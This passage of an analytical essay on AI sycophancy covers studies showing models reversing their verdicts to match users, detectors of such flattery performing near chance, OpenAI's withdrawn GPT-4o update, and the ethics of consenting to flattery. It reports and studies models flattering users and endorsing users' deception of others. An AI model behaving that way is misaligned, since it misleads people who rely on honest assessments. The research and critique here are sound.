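Flagging individual replies would require software that can recognise flattery. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build it for one kind of sycophancy, in which a model reverses its view to match the user's. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept the choices on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again in a new conversation, with the user stating the opposite preference without offering a new argument. If the verdict flipped, they labelled the reply sycophantic. The models flipped in 5% to 56% of replies, and the more capable ones flipped less.

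The detectors had to recognise these reversals from the reply alone. On test sets where guessing would be right half the time, the best detector was right 65% of the time on average across five families of models. Language models without special training did little better than guessing when Jiang and colleagues asked them to judge the replies. On replies from one recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, every detector was close to chance.

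Sycophancy is also harder to detect in new models, because a detector trained on one family of models often does poorly on another. Detectors trained on nine open models at once did better. Given one sycophantic and one steady reply from an OpenAI model, the best of these would rate the sycophantic one as more suspicious about 79% of the time.

A detector that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 25 of 100 replies flatter, and that a detector is right about 65% of the flattering replies and 65% of the honest ones. It will flag about 16 of the flattering replies and 26 of the honest ones. A flag therefore raises the chance that a reply flatters from 25% to only 38%. A reply without a flag still has a 15% chance of being flattery, but the woman might take the missing flag as proof that the reply is honest.

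The study also left out excessive praise and emotional validation, which make up much of the answer she received. But Jiang and colleagues told the models not to open by mentioning the user's preference, so that the detectors could not rely on obvious phrases. Everyday flattery may therefore be easier to catch. A developer also has the whole conversation, and could ask its model the same question in neutral terms to see whether the verdict changes. That would probably improve the flags, but the developer would then have to explain why it showed the user the less steady of the two answers.

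### What an honest account of incentives would contain

To disclose its incentives, a company would have to state which kinds of reply it rewarded in training and how much users' approval counted. It should report what it found when it tested for flattery, or admit that it did not test. It should also say what it gains when users are pleased, and how sure it is of its explanation.

OpenAI's two statements about the withdrawn GPT-4o update meet part of this standard. In them, OpenAI says that training rewarded users' clicks, among other things, and concedes that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback. In the second statement, it admits that its checks before release included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The tests it did run looked good, and its trial with users measured clicks, preferences between replies and patterns of use, none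 of which would show whether a pleased user had been told the truth. OpenAI also says that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

In its statements, OpenAI does not say how much weight the clicks carried, how often the update flattered people, or what the company gains from users' approval. Its explanation of the flattery is also tentative, since it calls the explanation an "early assessment" and each of the changes it blames had looked beneficial on its own.

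The disclosure also came too late for the people who needed it. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concedes that its release notes contained too little information. Anyone who asked about a family quarrel that weekend had only the reply itself to judge by. OpenAI promised to explain known limitations when it announced later updates.

OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This remedy would itself need to be disclosed, because it still measures whether users are pleased. It may well reduce crude flattery, which people can tire of, but the woman could remain satisfied for years with a verdict that ended her friendship with her brother.

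Disclosing incentives supports the split claim most strongly on the covert-influence account, because a good disclosure would tell users who is influencing them, how and why. Susser and colleagues find that ordinary notices leave this out. Even a good disclosure would not tell the woman how far to adjust her view of this reply.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Older evidence on incentive disclosure comes from human advisers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse and that recipients do not discount it enough. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail, which involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately.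 Before guessing, they received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.

The experimenters paid one group of advisers when the estimators guessed accurately, and told the estimators this. They paid the other two groups more when the estimators guessed too high. For one of these two groups, they disclosed the incentive in a note in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion.

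| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. Estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors than those who did not. The increases in suggestions and errors were statistically significant, but the increase in the gap was not.

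People tended to underestimate the coin jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices and conflicted advisers in one group wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew of the conflict. The evidence that disclosure can worsen advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that people fail to react to disclosure.

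People may still find it hard to adjust enough for a warning. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person who wanted their answer to be artificially high. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

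Cain offers two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Neither explanation applies directly to a chatbot, which has no obvious reason to flatter more because its website carries a notice. The second could apply to the people who build it, who may feel less need to fix a fault they have admitted. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, suggest that the most important effect of relying on disclosure may be that it replaces efforts to reduce the conflict of interest itself.

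Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it can reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisers think the norm is to put clients or themselves first. Cain and Banker reply that the favourable experiments mostly concern deliberate lies that are easy to identify. In one, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, and feedback often exposed those who had gone outside it. They argue that disclosure works less well when advisers are biased without meaning to be and can plausibly defend what they said. AI flattery is more like this kind of bias. No feedback will show the woman how far she was in the right, and the chatbot's answer is easy to defend because her brother did embarrass her.

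One side effect of disclosure by human advisers is probably weaker with chatbots. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that disclosure lowers people's trust in advice but can also make them worry that rejecting it would look like an accusation. People comply less when they can quietly leave, according to Cain and Banker, and the woman can close the chat window without offending anyone.

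### Disclosure chosen for its effect

Disclosure may also be a form of manipulation. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, discusses Wang's argument about FICO, the credit-scoring system that most American lenders use. Wang argues that publishing how the score works teaches borrowers to see its standards as natural, so that they try to meet them and stop asking whether the system is fair. Klenk doubts that this exploits a weakness in the borrowers, but agrees that openness can be manipulative. On the indifference account, whether it is manipulative depends on why a company chose its particular way of being open. A company that sincerely wants to explain its algorithm might decide to make a video. Klenk counts that choice as manipulative if the company's reason is to win favour with users and scholars, but not if its reason is that videos help people learn.

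A company could similarly try ten wordings of a notice about flattery and keep the one that most increased trust. This might work because, as Cain points out, disclosure sometimes makes an adviser more credible. A patient who hears that a drug's maker funds her doctor's research may admire the doctor's candour, or assume the doctor is an expert on the drug. A notice that made the company seem unusually honest could make the next piece of flattery more persuasive. On Klenk's account, the company would then have manipulated its users, even though the notice was true.

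On Klenk's account, a clumsy notice that nobody understood would not be manipulative if the company meant it to inform people, while a clear and helpful one would be if the company had chosen its wording only to please a regulator. Klenk accepts this strange result because the definition concerns the influencer's motives, and the effects on people count separately in judging how bad the manipulation is. Companies usually have several motives at once, and Klenk tentatively suggests that the wish to inform need not be the only one, so long as it would have led to the same choice in a range of other circumstances. One could ask, for example, whether the company would have kept the clearest wording if that wording had made people use the chatbot less.

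### Whether a disclaimer changes what praise is

A disclaimer might also remove the wrong by making clear that nobody vouches for the chatbot's praise. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that a lie is a false statement whose truth the speaker warrants, or vouches for. An actor who shouts on stage that the theatre is on fire vouches for nothing and so does not lie. A chatbot probably cannot vouch for anything, but the company that offers its answers can. If the company made clear that it does not, and that nobody else does, "your story is excellent" might no longer be a lie, if it was one before.

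Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher who writes on lying, describes contexts that suspend the usual presumption of truthfulness. The suspension is justified only if it serves a worthwhile purpose and people can see that it does. A user who asks a chatbot to play an adoring fan creates such a context, and the praise that follows is part of the role-play. But the woman asked whether she had behaved badly, and suspending truthfulness would defeat the purpose of her question.

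It is even harder for a company to disclaim a chatbot's answers when it sells the chatbot as a source of advice. OpenAI says that it wants ChatGPT to help people make decisions, and that it has a responsibility to adjust now that so many rely on it for guidance. Suppose a surveyor charged for a report on a house but added that nobody should rely on any of it. Buyers who believed that would have no reason to pay for the report. A newspaper can label its horoscopes as entertainment because it offers them only as that. A company that invites people to rely on a chatbot's judgments is vouching for them to some extent, even if it adds a disclaimer.

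A general disclaimer has the same weakness as a general warning. The company presumably wants to stand behind the three honest verdicts and disown the flattering one, but it cannot do so without knowing which is which. A narrow disclaimer might work better. It could say, for instance, that compliments on a first draft are encouragement, and that users who want an assessment should ask for one. That could be honest if the chatbot then gave a real assessment. The company could not draw a similar distinction in the woman's case, because she had already asked for an assessment.

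### Anthropic's disclosure test

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, treats influence as suspect if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person about it. This test resembles what De Marco and Douglas call hypothetical disclosure, in which whoever exerts an influence must be willing to defend it openly but need not tell anyone about it. They observe that such willingness does little to help people notice the influence.

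The test should catch deliberate manipulation. A chatbot that praised people's business plans to sell them a subscription would presumably not want to say so. Unintended flattery is harder to catch. If the woman asked why the chatbot took her side, it could comfortably answer that her brother had embarrassed her in front of the family. It might have nothing to hide, because the reasons it can give need not include the bias it learned in training. The constitution also includes an instruction to Claude not to be sycophantic, so this test is not the only safeguard.

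The test would be harder to pass if it applied to the developer and to the pattern across many replies. Anthropic or OpenAI could ask whether it would be comfortable printing, under the woman's answer, that the chatbot would probably have sided with her brother if he had asked instead. Most companies would surely be reluctant, and their reluctance would at least show them that something was wrong with the reply. But a company that did not mind printing this would pass without changing the reply.

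## What it takes to consent to being flattered

A company that tells users about flattery has not asked them to agree to it, and the volenti maxim applies only if they agree. If the woman has a claim to a fair answer about her brother, she could perhaps give up that claim, as a patient who consents to an operation gives up her claim not to be cut. Philosophers debate how informed, free and competent a person must be for consent to have this effect, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (2021) notes.

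### The usual conditions

Medical ethics has the most developed theory of consent. On a widely accepted view, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, decides voluntarily and knows enough of the relevant facts. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (*The Code That Binds Us*, 2024) think these conditions raise similar questions about technology, such as which users can consent and how companies should inform them.

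Lawyers have disagreed about how much doctors must tell patients before they consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three standards: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. The customary standard would require little of chatbot companies, because they have had little time to develop customs. A reasonable person asking a chatbot about a family quarrel would surely want to know that it tends to side with whoever is telling the story.

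People who join medical trials often overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks, even after a proper explanation. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* nevertheless argues that valid consent requires little understanding. People must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to, which means that both sides must have the same idea of what the consent will permit. If a patient agrees to let his doctor "draw" his blood because he thinks she wants to sketch it, he has not permitted her to use a needle. But he need not understand how the procedure would affect his interests.

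How much the woman must understand therefore depends on which claim she is giving up. To give up a claim to an honest assessment, she only has to know that the chatbot will agree with her whatever she says. To give up a claim against having her beliefs changed without good reasons, she also has to know that flattery may make her surer of herself even when she recognises it, which many people would find hard to believe about themselves.

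Chatbot companies rarely coerce anyone into accepting flattery, but a lack of alternatives may still make consent involuntary. Some philosophers think that a poor patient does not consent voluntarily to a risky trial if it is his only way to get a life-saving drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a rich patient whose only cure has nasty side effects would then be unable to consent to the cure. One possible answer is that an offer undermines consent only if the offer itself unfairly removes options. On this view, the woman could consent even if every chatbot flattered, so long as the company asking her had not taken away an honest alternative. The assent account is stricter because it requires that she be able to refuse.

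The conditions for consent also vary with the stakes. A nurse need not explain the remote risks of a needle prick, but a surgeon must explain an operation. Consent requires more care when the intervention is risky or touches on controversial values, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. Praise for a birthday poem therefore hardly requires consent, while a verdict on a family quarrel requires more careful consent, especially if it comes from a company that profits when users are pleased.

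Someone who agrees to long-term flattery should be able to withdraw her consent whenever she likes, though withdrawing will not undo what the flattery has already led her to believe. In most commercial dealings, consent is final, and someone who has sold a car cannot demand it back after a change of heart. Long-term flattery is more like medical treatment than a sale because it continues to act on the person who agreed to it, and a patient can call off an operation at any point before the surgeon begins.

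### Terms of service, warnings and requests

Suppose the woman ticked a box accepting the terms when she opened her account, and the terms mentioned the AI's tendency to favour the user's opinions. She did not read them, so she did not understand that she was consenting to flattery and giving up a claim to honest answers. Some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to learn the facts is enough for consent, even if the person neglects it. That seems right when a doctor has explained the treatment in plain words and the patient did not listen. It is less convincing when a company puts the relevant sentence on page thirty, where it expects nobody to read it.

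When the terms warn that replies may be inaccurate, they are describing mistakes, and users can accept the risk of mistakes without agreeing to a bias in their own favour. Accepting the terms once for all future conversations also resembles the blanket permission that bioethicists discourage, in which a patient agrees in advance to whatever the doctor thinks best.

A warning label informs a user, but if she reads it and keeps typing, it is unclear what she has agreed to. Conduct can express consent when a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient holds out an arm to a nurse with a syringe. No convention makes sending another message a waiver of honesty. She may continue because she expects to see through the flattery or hopes for an honest reply. *The ethics of psychological manipulation* (2025) describes users who consciously recognise manipulative strategies and still fail to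 protect themselves. These users have not agreed to the manipulation just because they noticed it.

Continuing to use a chatbot after being told it may flatter her might at least show that a user accepts a risk. A hiker who walks past a sign about falling rocks has little reason to complain if one hits him, unless the landowner rolled it down the hill. The company is somewhere between a landowner who leaves the slope alone and one who rolls the rocks. It may not have wanted the chatbot to flatter anyone, but it trained the chatbot and could train it differently.

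The woman comes closest to consent if she types "just tell me I was right". She is asking for agreement about one quarrel and seems not to expect a verdict. If she then takes the answer as comfort, she has received what she asked for. But people also use such words when they want reassurance only if it is true, as when someone on the way to the airport says "tell me I locked the door". If the woman meant her request that way, and the developer had trained the chatbot to treat it as permission to flatter, she and the developer did not share an understanding, and she did not give up her claim to an honest answer. The chatbot could find out which she meant by asking whether she wants comfort or an opinion.

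Even a clear request for flattery has limits. If she asks the next morning whether she owes her brother an apology, she wants an assessment again, and the previous night's request no longer applies. It is also unclear whether she agreed to any lasting change in her beliefs, since asking to hear that she was right is not the same as asking to be convinced of it. Similarly, a man who asks a friend to let him win at chess probably hasn't agreed to come away with a false idea of how well he plays.

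### Agreeing to be misled

Consent seems to require knowing what will happen, but people can be misled only if they do not know. Korsgaard's argument that nobody can accept a false promise relies on this conflict. The conflict is less severe if people can agree to a kind of treatment without knowing the details. People at a magic show do not know how the coin will disappear, but they know the magician will mislead them about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation suggests that misdirection in games, like playing on an audience's emotions in drama, may not be wrong at all.

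The audience at a magic show consents to an illusion, and the coin still seems to vanish even though everyone knows it is a trick. But nobody goes home believing that coins vanish. The audience agreed to an illusion that ends with the show, and a magician who used misdirection to sell them worthless shares during the interval would go beyond what they agreed to.

Researchers who study placebos need a more serious kind of deception. A placebo is an inert treatment that can relieve symptoms, largely because the patient expects it to work. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, discuss an experiment on 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome. The experimenters told the women they were testing four drugs, but used two forms of one drug and two placebos. Miller and colleagues think explaining the deception afterwards does not cancel the disrespect,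 just as compensation does not cancel the violation of a right.

Miller and colleagues propose authorised deception instead. The consent form states that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and will explain those parts at the end. It adds that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the main risks accurately. Participants still do not know how the researchers will deceive them, so their consent is not fully informed, but they can decide whether to take part in a study that involves deception. Miller and colleagues argue that if many people refused, that would cast doubt on deceiving them without asking. A company that avoided asking users about flattery for fear of losing them would face the same objection.

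Forewarning participants may make them suspicious, and the effect may then disappear. In an earlier experiment described by Miller and colleagues, Wiener and Erker had 68 psychology students read transcripts from a rape trial and told them either the true verdict or a false one. Half the students had read beforehand that the researchers might purposefully misinform them, but this made no difference to how they assigned responsibility. The result offers some reassurance, though psychology students may expect such tricks anyway.

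Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the idea with a placebo painkiller. They told 40 adults, mostly students, that the study compared a new anaesthetic cream with a moisturiser, but both creams were the same moisturiser. They also told half the participants, in writing and aloud, that they had deliberately misdescribed parts of the study. They then applied painful heat to two patches of each person's forearm, secretly lowering the temperature on the patch with the supposed anaesthetic so that the cream would seem to work. In the final trial, they used the same temperature on both patches.

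Participants rated their pain from 0 to 10. In the final trial, the supposed anaesthetic reduced ratings by an average of 1.05 points among participants who had been warned about the deception and 1.40 among those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but a large difference remained possible because each group had only 20 people. A rough calculation from the reported averages and their spread suggests that the warning could have reduced the effect by as much as 1.6 points or increased it by as much as 0.9. The placebo clearly worked on people who had agreed to some deception, but it is unclear whether the warning weakened the effect.

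Nobody in either group refused to take part after reading the form. At the end, 13 of the 20 forewarned participants clearly preferred having been warned, six had no strong preference, and one would rather not have known. But 17 of the 20 unwarned participants did not wish they had been warned. Most people in both groups were content with whatever they had received, so a company cannot infer from users' satisfaction with flattery that they would have agreed to it beforehand.

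Authorised deception depends on safeguards that chatbots generally lack. In Martin and Katz's study, an ethics committee had approved the protocol, the deception ended with the session, and the participants learned exactly what had happened afterwards. The woman may never find out which replies misled her, and the company whose chatbot flatters her also decides how to describe the risks. An outside body could check that description, and the company could regularly send users a list of verdicts the chatbot would have reversed if the other person had asked.

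Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* offers another solution, indirect consent, by which some people can autonomously choose to take part in research that deceives them. For example, a participant might let a trusted friend hear the full plan and decide for her. Few people seem likely to do this before asking a chatbot about a quarrel.

Miller and colleagues also object to deception by doctors who already treat the participants, because patients rely on their own doctor to be truthful. The women's usual specialist ran the irritable bowel experiment. A chatbot that someone consults every week about her family is more like that specialist than like a stranger running an experiment.

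### Placebos given openly

Some placebos may not require deception. Relias Media's *Placebo effect eases pain* reports an experiment in which participants had come to associate a placebo with pain relief, and the effect persisted after the researchers told them what it was. Schafer, one of the researchers, thinks that doctors who used this method after surgery would have to tell patients that a placebo would replace the real drug at some point. They could keep the date of the switch secret to preserve the effect. The patients would then know what kind of thing will happen but not when, much like someone who has read a warning label.

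However, pain relief is not a belief, so it cannot be mistaken. A patient can consistently think that a cream is inert and that her arm hurts less. It is harder for the woman to think both that the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever she had done and that its agreement shows she was right. Openly given placebos therefore make it plausible that people can consent to comfort. They offer less support for the idea that people can consent to distorted beliefs, especially since patients want the pain relief, whereas few people who ask for advice want the wrong answer.

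How people feel about a placebo also depends on whether their condition improves. In *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients*, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much a placebo would affect their feeling of being deceived, their trust and their mood. The median rating across these questions was 4 if their condition improved, 7 if it stayed the same and 8 if it got worse. If people feel similarly about flattery, the woman may not mind being flattered until her brother stops calling.

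### Consent that undermines itself

A user who consents to months of flattery, rather than to a single comforting reply, must be able to judge along the way whether she still wants it. Flattery affects that judgement. Cheng and colleagues found that it makes people trust a chatbot more and makes them more willing to return to it. If she considers after three months whether to continue, her confidence in the chatbot will come partly from its flattery, so her renewed consent may be too weak to release the company from any duty.

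This argument could also rule out consent that is valid. A good teacher wins a pupil's trust and shapes the judgment the pupil uses to decide whether to stay another year, but the pupil's decision is still valid. The difference must be in how the trust grows. The pupil's trust depends on the lessons being sound, whereas flattery can increase trust whether or not the chatbot's replies are any good. The argument therefore counts against renewed consent only to the extent that the user wants to continue because of the flattery rather than the chatbot's usefulness. Often both contribute, and users can't easily tell them apart.

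The woman could avoid the problem by agreeing to three months of supportive replies before she discusses anything personal with the chatbot. The arrangement would end after that unless she renewed it. She could review it away from the chatbot, perhaps by showing some of its answers to a friend who knows her brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that people can autonomously bind their future selves, as when they sign instructions about later medical care, and finds waivers easiest to accept when people can take them back.

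If the woman told the chatbot to stop flattering her, it should stop at once, without a review. If she asked for more flattery than she had originally agreed to, the chatbot could wait for the next review. Similarly, in medicine, a patient's refusal normally counts even if it rests on a simple misunderstanding, although consent based on the same misunderstanding might not.

Prior consent with regular reviews seems to answer the argument, but few users have had the chance to give it. Someone who has used flattering chatbots for years is no longer deciding from a neutral position, though a few weeks with a blunter chatbot might help. A user who switched on a flattery setting once and forgot about it would have given prior consent but never reviewed it.

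Prior consent also would not prevent harm between reviews. If the woman agreed to the flattery with a clear head in January and fell out with her brother in February, the company might not have wronged her, but she could still lose him. If we consider only her own claims against the company, this case gives the strongest support to the view that consent cures the wrong but not the harm.

### Servility and claims that nobody can waive

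People may be unable to give up some claims to respect, however carefully they consent. The right not to become a slave is the standard example, and the right to leave a medical trial may be another. Thomas Hill's work on servility suggests a reason to include respect for a person's judgement. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) recalls his earlier suggestion that an Uncle Tom, an overly deferential wife and an extremely self-deprecating person lack self-respect because they do not appreciate their equal basic rights, either being unaware of their equal status or valuing it too little. A user who asked a chatbot to agree with her about everything for the rest of her life might be similar, if she did so because she thought her own judgement not worth informing.

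van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, have a broader worry about self-respect. Chatbots imitate human conversation but lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between people requires. van der Rijt and colleagues argue that people who treat chatbots much as they would treat other people may therefore fail to respect themselves. An honest chatbot would presumably raise this problem too, so it is not a special objection to flattery.

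On the liberal view, people have a right to information but no duty to receive it. Patients may prefer to let a doctor make certain decisions without describing every option, and some have asked their doctors to lie if the outlook is hopeless. Someone who asks for lies may be failing to respect herself, but it would not follow that the doctor wrongs her by agreeing, or that anyone else is entitled to prevent it.

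Hill's account of servility allows this answer, because it concerns how people regard their rights, not whether they insist on them every time. If the woman knows she is entitled to an honest opinion but would rather have comfort tonight, her choice need not mean she thinks less of herself.

A liberal can still refuse to let people sign away the power to stop the flattery, since signing it away would remove later choices that the liberal wants to protect. That power is of little use to someone who can't find out whether she is being flattered. So if the woman sincerely asked whether the chatbot was still flattering her, the company would owe her a true answer, even if she had waived her claim to honest opinions on everything else.

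### People who have not consented, or cannot

In an example from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a patient who lets his doctor take blood does not allow anyone else to put a needle in his arm. Likewise, the woman's consent does not remove any claims her brother had.

His claim to the two thousand pounds is against his sister, and it is less clear what claims he has against the company. If the chatbot only makes her surer of herself, he may suffer a harm without the company having wronged him. He would have a stronger complaint if the chatbot encouraged her not to repay him, or called him cruel after hearing only her side. A solicitor who encouraged a client to ignore a valid debt could not excuse himself by saying she had asked for support. Cheng and colleagues found that models endorse users' actions even when users mention manipulating or deceiving someone, so such cases are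 plausible. A company cannot ask permission from everyone its users complain about. If it owes these people anything, it has to limit what the chatbot will endorse, whatever the user has agreed to.

Children generally cannot give valid consent to flattery. In medicine, a parent or another proxy can decide for a child, but only to protect the child's interests. By that standard, a parent's permission would not automatically cover flattery that keeps a child talking to a chatbot. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted on related concerns when it ordered Luka, which makes the Replika companion chatbots, to stop processing Italian users' data. According to Manzini and colleagues, the authority cited the lack of age checks and replies that conflicted with the safeguards Italian law gives children and vulnerable people.

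Adults can also temporarily lose the capacity to consent. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists worsening mental health problems and delusional thinking among the reported harms of sycophancy. Someone who is becoming delusional may plead with a chatbot to agree, but the illness that makes agreement dangerous can also impair the judgement behind the request. An earlier instruction may deserve more weight. A man with a history of mania could write, while he is well, that the chatbot should challenge any sudden plan to spend his savings. If he asked it to praise such a plan during a manic episode, it should follow the earlier instruction.

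## Settings that let users choose how agreeable a chatbot is

Users have to act to choose an agreeableness setting, so their choice seems to be better evidence of consent than a notice they can scroll past. How much better depends on what the setting changes, which the option names do not make clear.

### The controls and their limits

As of autumn 2026, ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which OpenAI defines as the style and tone of its replies. The options are Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical, and users who don't choose one get Default, which OpenAI calls "clear and neutral". OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that one default "clearly can't meet everyone's needs". In December 2025, OpenAI added controls that let users ask for more or less warmth and enthusiasm, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and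 enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

No setting is labelled "agreeableness". Candid comes closest, since OpenAI promises it gives honest feedback and recommends it where sugarcoating would get in the way. This description makes honesty sound like one style among several. OpenAI recommends Friendly for personal reflection and help with decisions, so the woman might well choose it to discuss her brother.

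OpenAI tells users that a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, ranks rules and instructions by authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, no instruction in a conversation can override rules at the highest rank, called root. In October 2025 the company added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, with examples about relationship advice. So even if the woman chooses Friendly, ChatGPT should not urge her to cut off her brother. A rule against ordinary flattery would be equally firm only if OpenAI ranked it above users' instructions.

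Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets businesses that build products on Claude adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's bounds, and lets users adjust it further within the bounds those businesses allow. Under the constitution, Claude should be more careful with instructions that unlock new behaviour than with instructions to be more conservative. Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for a person if it isn't harsh. This implies that Claude can use a gentler tone without changing its assessment.

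### How GPT-4o came back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had withdrawn GPT-4o's most flattering update months earlier, but many people were still fond of the model and protested under #Keep4o. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about 24 hours, as Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology.

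In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, ending a six-month reprieve. It explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It added that newer models now had a Friendly style and a warmth control, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI went ahead, though software developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products.

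The people who protested asked for a familiar voice, which they could want without wanting flattery, so their protests do not show that they consented to it. The 0.1% figure may understate how many people wanted the model. OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, so its share among people who could choose it was presumably higher, and some who would have liked it may never have looked for it.

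### Tone, selection and verdict

A control marked "warmer" could change a reply's tone, what it mentions, or its verdict. Suppose the chatbot's plain answer to the woman is: "Your brother chose a bad moment, but he had a point. You promised to repay him by the spring, and then you booked a holiday. I would apologise for walking out and tell him when he will get his money."

With only the tone changed, it might answer: "What a horrible way for a family dinner to end. I can see why you wanted to get out of there. I do think he had a point about the money, though, because you'd promised it by the spring and then booked a holiday. He did pick a bad moment. Could you ring him tomorrow, say sorry for walking out, and tell him when you'll pay?"

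If the user changes the setting, the chatbot might answer, "He raised a private matter in front of the whole family, which put you on the spot. It's natural that you wanted to leave. He could have spoken to you alone."

If the verdict changed, the chatbot might answer, "You were right to walk out. He was the one who behaved badly, and you don't owe him an apology."

A user can choose a warmer tone without choosing to believe anything false. If every reply is kind, she knows that kindness doesn't mean she was right, just as patients of a cheerful nurse don't infer from his manner that their test results are good. The tone misleads her only if it softens criticism so much that she misses it.

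Selection is harder to judge. The reply that leaves out the debt contains nothing false, and she already knows what she owes. It can still mislead her about how much the debt matters, because people tend to take an adviser's silence on a point as a sign that the point is minor. She avoids this if she knows which subject the reply leaves out. A novelist who asks a friend to check only the spelling does not take silence about the plot as praise. But if a setting leaves out criticism on every subject, the user cannot tell whether the chatbot found no problems or omitted them.

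A verdict that a user has chosen in advance is useless as advice. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have been right or wrong. If a chatbot supports her 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong, its support should raise her confidence from 50% to 80%. If she sets it to support her every time, its support should leave her confidence at 50%. An intermediate setting is more likely to mislead her. If the chatbot supports her 95% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, its support should raise her confidence to only about 61%, but she would need to know both rates to work that out, and OpenAI's menu gives neither. She can sensibly choose a favourable verdict for comfort or as a game, but if she also relies on it, the belief she has chosen will be true only by luck.

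OpenAI's examples suggest that it is hard to change a chatbot's tone without also changing what it says. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how ChatGPT might give interview tips with more or less warmth. The cooler reply recommends researching the employer and confirming the practical arrangements. The warmer reply omits both and opens with "You've got this", which implies that the user will do well. OpenAI also illustrates how each personality might respond to a user who asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. With the Friendly, Candid and Professional personalities, ChatGPT says they probably are, while with Efficient it says that an hour's silence is too little to draw a conclusion from. These are short illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in practice.

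### What warmth does to accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested whether a warmer style changes what a model tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher collected 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies. They compared each model with its original version on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

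The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The study's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than any of these averages.

The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a wrong answer as their own belief, and to 11.9 points when they mentioned feeling sad. It shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model. Someone upset after walking out of a family dinner is more like the sad user than the admiring one, so warmth may reduce accuracy most when people are most likely to want it.

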